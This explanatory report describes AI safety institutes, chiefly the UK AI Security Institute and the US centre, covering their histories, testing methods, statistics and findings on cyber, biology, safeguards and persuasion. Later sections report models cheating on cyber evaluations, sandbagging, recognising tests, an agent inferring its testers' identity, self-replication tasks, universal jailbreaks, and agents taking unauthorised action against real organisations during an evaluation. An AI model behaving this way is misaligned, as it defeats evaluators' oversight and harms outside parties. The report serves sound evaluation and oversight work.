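# AI safety institutes: what they do, what they have produced, and how well they work

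## What is an AI safety institute, and how did the first ones come about?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence, usually without any power to regulate it. Its staff test what the most capable AI models can do, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon. They report their findings to government and often to the company that built the model. Institutes also conduct and fund research on making AI safer, write guidelines, and share their methods.

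The British and US governments announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute and is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US institute is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, and has changed its name twice. "AI safety institute" remains the general term, even for bodies that have never used it in their names.

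### Common features

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. It found that all three are part of government, have a core of technical specialists, and cannot issue binding rules. Their mandate covers the safety of advanced AI and little else, so most questions about AI in a particular sector stay with that sector's agency.

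Araujo and colleagues see advantages in this design. Companies may be more willing to give a government body access to their models because they fear stricter enforcement if they refuse, and other agencies can share sensitive information with such a body. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, add that only government bodies with the right clearances may be able to run certain tests that touch on national security. Araujo and colleagues also think that having no regulatory power keeps an institute small, quick and out of some political fights. They mostly write that these things "may" have happened, so these are plausible arguments more than findings. They also report critics' complaints that the institutes are too specialised, redundant given existing standards bodies, or so close to industry that their impartiality could suffer.

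It is not always clear what counts as an AI safety institute. The European Union's AI Office evaluates general-purpose models much as an institute does, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act and can request information from developers and impose sanctions. The UK institute has no comparable powers. It cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

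### What the institutes test, and how

The institutes concentrate on frontier models. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed in November 2023, defines these as general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. Because that standard rises as models improve, a model that qualified in 2023 would not qualify now. Developers are the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

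An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, an account they wrote in November 2024 as the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, describe several methods that the institute combines because no single test is enough:

- Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick reading of its abilities.
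- In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth.
- Human uplift studies resemble randomised controlled trials. People who stand in for likely users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt a task with AI, and the researchers measure whether it gives them a boost.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they already had. A model may answer hard chemistry questions correctly and still provide little uplift if its users could have found the same answers in a library or could not have acted on them anyway.

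In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its public release. This lets the developer change the model or its protections before the public has access. Institutes also test models after release. Ilott and Leung write that the UK institute never endorses the safety of a particular model, and that it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. A developer's statement that an institute tested its model is therefore not evidence that the model did well.

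A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. The developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way around such measures. Testers treat capability and safeguards as separate because a model can have a dangerous ability that its safeguards keep most users from reaching. A later jailbreak can expose that ability.

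Safeguards offer much less protection in an open-weight model. The developer has published the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its refusals. The developer cannot take those copies back, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and can add filters or withdraw access later. The AI Security Institute reports on its home page that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, testing a new closed model also gives governments some months' notice of what anyone will be able to run without restrictions.

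### Three functions, and the place of education

Araujo and colleagues sort the work of the first institutes into research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly practical: staff study how to measure dangerous capabilities and make models safer, and they fund or work with outside researchers. Standards work includes guidelines and protocols that aim to change what companies and governments do. It can be hard to separate from research. Araujo and colleagues discuss the US institute's 2024 draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models as an example of research, but say that it borders on the policy recommendations found in standards work. Cooperation means acting as a go-between for governments, industry and the public, including efforts to reach scientific consensus. The UK institute, for example, provided the secretariat for an international scientific review of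 AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

In this scheme, evaluation is part of all three functions rather than a fourth. Researchers devise the tests, standards work turns the better ones into agreed procedures, and cooperation gives governments common terms for discussing the results. Variengien and Martinet instead list evaluation, foundational research and information exchange as the main functions, but the underlying activities are largely the same.

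Neither scheme has a heading for education. Most of it fits under research, in the part that Araujo and colleagues call building the field, which includes grants, open calls for collaborators, partnerships with universities, and free tools. The best-known tool is Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software for running evaluations. By November 2024 other governments and some leading developers were using it, according to Ilott and Leung, and the institute was adding dozens of ready-made evaluations. The rest of education fits under cooperation. Institutes brief ministers and officials, and Variengien and Martinet suggest they could lend experts to countries that lack the skills to test models themselves.

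The first institutes put different amounts of effort into each function. In October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues published their study, only the UK institute had released significant work on concrete evaluations. The US institute had the most detailed plans. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development, and it planned to draw on its partners' evaluations.

### From taskforce to institute

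Britain usually gets credit for the idea of an AI safety institute. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus on the most advanced models. A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes. In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The resulting Bletchley Declaration said that frontier AI models posed particular risks, both from deliberate misuse and from models not acting as their makers intend. The signatories were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI's power to amplify disinformation. Cyber and biological misuse have been central to the institutes' testing ever since.

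The British government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that month, and the US government announced its own institute within NIST. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave because the British process that led to Bletchley heavily influenced all of them. Others came soon after, some of them existing bodies that were given a new role. By November 2024, Ilott and Leung counted ten in a new international network.

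Ilott and Leung recall that at the start "there was no playbook" for such a body, and the UK institute's first mission was correspondingly broad. Variengien and Martinet report that it was to "minimise surprise" to Britain and humanity from fast and unforeseen progress in AI. By the institute's first anniversary, the mission had become to "equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". The second version makes it easier to hold an institute accountable, because it names a recipient (governments) and a product (measurements).

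### The British change of name

On 14 February 2025 the UK institute became the AI Security Institute. Its mission is now to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with the word "risks" replacing "safety".

The institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. In November 2024 its tests covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, models that act autonomously, safeguards, and effects on society. The research areas later listed on the AI Security Institute's website still include cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy, influence on people's views, and the resilience of society. They also include alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that may not). Researchers have traditionally classed both as safety research, and neither looks like security in the ordinary sense of defence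 against hostile people.

### The American changes of name

In June 2025 the US Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents this as a break with the past. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The charge is slightly odd, because the institute had no regulatory powers and companies were free to ignore its guidance. But CAISI's task list did differ in substance from the plans the institute had published in May 2024, which Araujo and colleagues quote at length.

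| Subject | Plans of 2024 | Task list since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test advanced models before release for "potential and emerging risks"; document the range of existing risks | Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Research and guidance | Improve safety guidelines and tools, including safeguards, model security and ways to detect AI-made content | Develop guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems; help industry to develop voluntary standards |
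| Foreign models | No separate item in the quoted plans | Assess adversaries' systems for capabilities, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries | Engage globally on AI standards | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad; ensure US dominance of international standards |

The centre stayed inside NIST and kept its main work of testing models with the developers' consent. But its new list of tasks does not contain the word "safety" or include training people. The change from "emerging" to "demonstrable" risks could also matter in practice, because the possibility that a future model might escape human control fits "emerging" better than "demonstrable". The tasks mention covert malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems.

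The second renaming changed little beyond the wording. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), and it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its six tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of 2025 nearly word for word, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

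The new name can mislead. Superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), but the centre's remit is much wider and covers commercial AI systems in general. The assessments on NIST's page include one of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model mentioned above. That assessment still carries the name CAISI.

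### Who runs them

In November 2026 the UK institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. Oliver Ilott was director in November 2024. The institute's "About" page has continued to list Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. Jade Leung, who helped to establish the institute, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

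Chris Fall resigned as director of the US centre in July 2026 after three months in the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

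## How does an institute test an AI model, and what have its tests found?

The British and American institutes both tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, soon after the Chinese company Z.ai released it. Both published fairly full accounts of their methods, covering most of the steps in a test. Tests of closed models before release differ mainly in how the institute gets access and who sees the results.

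### Access to the model

The developer of a closed model gives the institute access to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through an interface that accepts requests from the institute's software. The UK institute (UK AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that developers sometimes gave it this access before public release, and sometimes with different safeguards from those on the public version. Training a model further is one way to find out what a determined attacker could get from it, but UK AISI often could not do this.

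An institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US centre, CAISI, downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. A configuration mistake can make a model look weaker than it is, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores.

Testers also have to decide which safeguards to leave on. To compare abilities, CAISI used versions of the American models without their outer filters, because a request blocked by a filter would have counted as a failure. To test safeguards, it used the versions available to the public. All the models kept their refusal training throughout. The capability scores therefore measure what a model can do with few safeguards, and an ordinary user of a closed model would often get less help.

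### Tasks, tools and budgets

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, why, and which steps they would need help with. They then choose tasks that represent those steps. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks also puts choosing tasks first, followed by running the tests and analysing the results.

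In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute describes two kinds of cyber test that it used on GLM-5.2:

- Narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The institute used 70 of them and graded them by the experience a person would need: 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.
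- Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to link many steps into one attack. The range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

The choice of tasks can change the result substantially. CAISI evaluated another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. The model matched American models about two months old on DeepSeek's own figures, but only a model about eight months old on CAISI's tests. A developer can choose benchmarks on which its model does well. Public questions can also leak into training data, so the model may have already seen them. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it had the results and included two tests that are not public. NIST started a wider testing programme in July 2026 that also uses data kept from developers, according to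 PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Most cyber and software tasks need an agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. Testers also limit the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model can read and write. The UK institute allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task and 100 million for each run through a range.

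A model's score depends partly on its scaffold and token budget. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A published score therefore applies to a model with the tools and budget used in the test, and the same model could do better with different ones.

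### Scoring and reporting

Models do not behave the same way every time, so testers repeat each task. The UK institute gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each narrow task and ten runs through the range. In the tests behind the *Trends Report*, the institute usually made ten attempts at each task.

Some tasks are easy to score. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text, and a program checks the string. Written answers are harder to score. When a model writes laboratory instructions, the UK institute has another AI model mark them from 1 to 10 against a rubric. A score below 5 means that at least one essential part is missing. The institute then had people follow some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the marks. It still lists the quality of these automatic markers as a problem it is working on.

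To compare a model with people, the institute either has specialists answer the same questions or asks experts how long a task would take. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. Those scores were measured, whereas the 20 hours for "The Last Ones" and the task lengths behind many of the institute's trends are estimates.

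The results then go to government and, if the developer is cooperating, to the developer. Until the end of 2025 the UK institute shared its findings mainly in these two ways, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Trends Report* gives aggregate results, leaves most models and companies unnamed, and withholds the details of high-risk tasks. These omissions make sense as a way to prevent misuse, but they keep outsiders from checking much of the work. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are easier to check because they name the models and give scores for each benchmark. The GLM-5.2 assessment also gives a margin of error for nearly every score.

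### Inspect

Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, divides a test into three parts. The dataset is a list of tasks, each with an input for the model and usually a target, such as the correct answer. The solver is the procedure that turns the input into an output. It may simply send the question to the model, or be an agent that keeps working with tools until it finishes or runs out of budget. The scorer compares the output with the target by exact match, by running a program, or by having another model grade the output.

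For a capture-the-flag test, the dataset would hold the instructions and the hidden string for each challenge. The solver would be an agent with access to an isolated computer, and the scorer would look for the string in the agent's answer. The institute can test a new model without changing anything else, and it can find out how much a better scaffold helps by changing only the solver. Inspect also keeps a transcript of each attempt, so a person can see how the model got its score.

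The US centre, CAISI, regularly uses Inspect. It tested GLM-5.2 and, earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro with an agent that comes with the software, and it rebuilt ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University, to run in Inspect. Other governments and developers were already using Inspect in 2024, and together these uses are good evidence that the tool has spread. Shared software does not by itself make scores comparable, because each institute still chooses its own tasks and budgets.

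UK AISI has kept adding to its testing tools. *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its posts, includes tools for isolating agents during tests, analysing transcripts, and stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

### When does a difference between two scores mean anything?

Suppose one model solves 12 of 40 tasks and another solves 16. The second model may not be better, even though it scored 40% and the first scored 30%. The 40 tasks are only a sample of those the institute could have set, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores.

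The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to another. For a share *p* of *n* tasks it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 7 percentage points for the first model and 8 for the second. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 11 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it would run from 11 points worse to 31 points better for the second model, which is too wide to show which model is better.

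The results are not really independent, however, because both models attempted the same tasks. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and a comparison task by task removes that shared variation. What matters then is how many tasks only one of the two models solved. Three patterns are consistent with the same two scores:

| Overlap between the models | Both solve | Only the first solves | Only the second solves | Standard error of the 10-point gap |
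|---|---|---|---|---|
| About what chance would give | 5 | 7 | 11 | 10.5 points |
| Large | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5.9 points |
| Complete | 12 | 0 | 4 | 4.7 points |

Pairing the results can cut the error by half or more, but it does nothing if the models succeed on unrelated tasks. Even with complete overlap, the gap in this example would not be quite convincing. It is a little over two standard errors, but it comes from just four tasks, and all four would favor the same model by chance one time in eight. The institute would need more tasks. With 400 tasks and the large overlap in the middle row, the standard error would fall below 2 points and a 10-point gap would be convincing.

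CAISI found a similar gap on a larger test of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, where GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 48.4%, with standard errors of about 3 points each. Even if the scores are treated as independent, the 9-point gap is slightly more than two standard errors of the difference. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, with standard errors of about 2 points, so these scores are too close to rank the two models.

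Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks give less information about a model's overall success rate than one attempt at each of 400 different tasks. UK AISI accounts for this by calculating a success rate for each task, then dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. More attempts make each task's rate more reliable, but they don't increase the number of tasks used in this calculation.

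*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST issued as AI 800-3, distinguishes two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the example above, if every result came out the same on each repeat, the second model would be 10 points better on those 40 tasks, but whether it was better on other similar tasks would still be uncertain. NIST's summary of the document, *New Report*, warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators should therefore say which one they are reporting and what they have assumed.

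The document also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It gave similar scores to simple averaging with narrower confidence intervals, but it requires more assumptions. It can also separate variation between attempts at the same question from variation between questions. On two sets of questions where the models averaged about 83%, they were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question about reading tables, but much less so for questions about logical fallacies. Extra attempts would presumably help more with the fallacies, and extra questions more with the tables. NIST's summary does not discuss pairing, but estimating the difficulty of questions that every model answered uses some of the same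 information.

CAISI uses a simpler relative of this method, item response theory, to combine results from many benchmarks into one number. Exam designers developed it to compare students. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The gap varied by subject, which a single number doesn't show. DeepSeek's model scored within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on each of three mathematics benchmarks and 33 points behind on abstract reasoning.

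### What the tests have found about capabilities

UK AISI's *Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models released up to October 2025, which showed rapid improvement in every field tested. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later they completed about half, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. In early 2023, the cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate were ones that would take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they were ones that would take an expert more than an hour. The institute estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months or less.

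Those figures are out of date. By May 2026 UK AISI was reporting that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. The *Trends Report* found that models still struggled with ranges, but by July 2026 four publicly released closed models had completed one, "The Last Ones". The institute said in 2025 that it meant to publish regular editions of the report, but its list of updates up to late October 2026 does not include a second one.

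Models first beat specialists on the institute's written biology questions in early 2024. By 2025 the best scored roughly 61%, compared with about 38% for the specialists. These questions mostly test knowledge. In a study closer to practical use, the institute had people without a scientific background write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with an AI model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds rather than of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, it would imply that about 54% of the AI group did.

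This is some of the strongest evidence of uplift in the *Trends Report* because it compares people with and without the model, but it only covers writing instructions. UK AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more did better. The second finding is hard to interpret because people who ask more questions may also be more persistent.

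The institute also tests for abilities a model would need to escape human control. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did better at the early steps than at copying themselves and staying in place, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

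Its results on social effects are more mixed. Larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the institute also found that researching political issues with a chatbot improved people's knowledge by almost the same amount as using ordinary internet search. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

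### What the tests have found about safeguards

The UK institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. But some systems had become much harder to break. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on one model. Breaking another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily.

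That 40-fold increase in effort is encouraging, but it compares only two models, and the time an attack takes depends on who is attempting it. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs to break a model may be a poor guide to future protection. Progress was also uneven, and simple, widely known attacks worked on some recent models. More capable models were not reliably better defended. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much work the company puts into defending its models.

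CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that a model's refusals can depend heavily on how a request is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw but had no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. A benchmark of only openly malicious requests would have made the model look safer than it was. Because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, anyone who runs it can also remove its refusals.

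### How far open-weight models trail

The two institutes have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by asking how old the closed model is that performs about equally well. Their results for 2026 are close but not identical:

| Model | Tested by | Subject | Closest comparison | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
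| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK | "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US | All fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on "The Last Ones" than a seven-month-old model that was itself below the frontier. The institute treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also has only eight narrow tasks at the expert level, so the standard error on a score there could be as much as 18 points.

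The British and US institutes used different sets of tasks to test GLM-5.2's cyber abilities and reached the same conclusion. Their agreement is reassuring because the US centre also assesses the state of international competition, which might incline it to find that Chinese models lag.

Relative costs have changed as well. In 2025 the US centre reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on cost as well as performance. In 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The UK institute estimated that a full run through a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Comparisons at equal token budgets don't capture the fact that a model several months behind, but a seventieth of the price, can make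 many more attempts for the same money.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST has since posted an item on the model, and Japan's institute published an assessment on 30 October. The institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That is a large gain for two months, though the ratio alone does not show how close the model came to the best closed models.

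### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes published their first joint tests in late 2024, examining an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Both models are now outdated. In July 2026 the institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, a week after its launch and just before the company was due to release the weights.

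*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

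On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. One success shows that the model can complete the attack, but with only ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to over 40%. For an attacker who can keep trying, the single success may matter more than the average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

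The institutes call the assessment preliminary, with good reason. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. Scores on the same benchmark can also shift between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, but 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, when CAISI tested it about two weeks earlier. Random variation could explain some of the difference, but a change in the set-up seems at least as likely.

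### What a test can miss

Testers in a hurry tend to underestimate what a model can do, because users go on finding better ways to use it for months. The improved scaffold that raised a model's cyber score by nearly 10 points took two weeks of concentrated work, about twice the time between Kimi K3's launch and the published assessment. Limits on computing power have the same effect. UK AISI reported in summer 2026 that raising the usual limits changed both the scores and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

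A model can inflate its score by cheating, which means getting credit for a task without doing what the testers meant to measure, for instance by finding the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look. In July 2026 the UK institute said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and the US centre has also written about the problem. Testers can catch some of it by reading transcripts, but a long agent run produces far more text than anyone can read closely, so the UK institute has built software to help.

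Models may also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, in ways that are hard to detect. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none. The search relied on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed sandbagging that the reasoning didn't reveal. In a few cases, models did identify that they were being tested and behaved differently.

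In April 2026 the UK institute described an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a model can tell that a safety institute is testing it, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

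During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at the UK institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, and in October it published an analysis of why the model Mythos 5 had attempted to attack outside software that others depend on. It has since tightened the security of its test environments and says that work remains. Realistic tests of dangerous abilities need tools and some connection to the outside world, and the incident shows that these carry a risk even when experts run the tests.

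Finally, a model that passes a test may still be far from able to cause harm. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm, and its designers built in a route to the target. Kimi K3's success shows that it could attack a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it a way in, but not that it could break into a well-run bank. The gap between test and harm is probably wider in biology, because someone with good instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Uplift studies narrow the gap by testing people, but they are slow and expensive, and an institute cannot ethically let one continue to the harmful act. NIST has published draft guidance on conducting these studies, which is open for comment until February 2027.

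## What safety research do the institutes do and fund besides testing?

Besides testing particular models before release, the institutes' staff study how AI affects people and how to keep it under control. The institutes also give grants to outside researchers and help international groups of scientists review the field's evidence. The UK institute appears to be the most active in all of this work.

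### The persuasion experiments

Staff at the UK institute worked with researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT to study how AI changes political opinions. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) posted a full account, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in July 2025, and the journal *Science* published the study on 4 December. It was the institute's first paper in *Science*, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Adam Beaumont (2025), its director at the time.

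Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. They measured persuasion by comparing final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

In the average condition, the AI moved opinion about 9 points towards its side. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

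The researchers also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive, including post-training, the training a developer does after a model has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Comparison | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 points | Higher where post-training was identical; no clear pattern among commercial models |
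| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model | Open models with and without one | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on persuasive conversations | Open models with and without it | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Plain instruction to be persuasive | +2.3 points | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o, against its other instructions |

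Model size mattered less than post-training. The researchers' trend line implies that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add about 3.2 points, less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

The reward model in the table is a second AI model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift someone's opinion most. At each turn, the persuading model drafts at least 12 replies and the reward model picks one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive system outside any large developer's control.

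Personalisation, which features in many warnings about AI propaganda, made the model only 0.4 points more persuasive. Telling the model to use facts and evidence had a much larger effect, and worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so other effects of the strategies could explain part of that relationship.

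More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts and 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI's ratings with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages and found close agreement (a correlation of 0.84), but all the messages came from one model.

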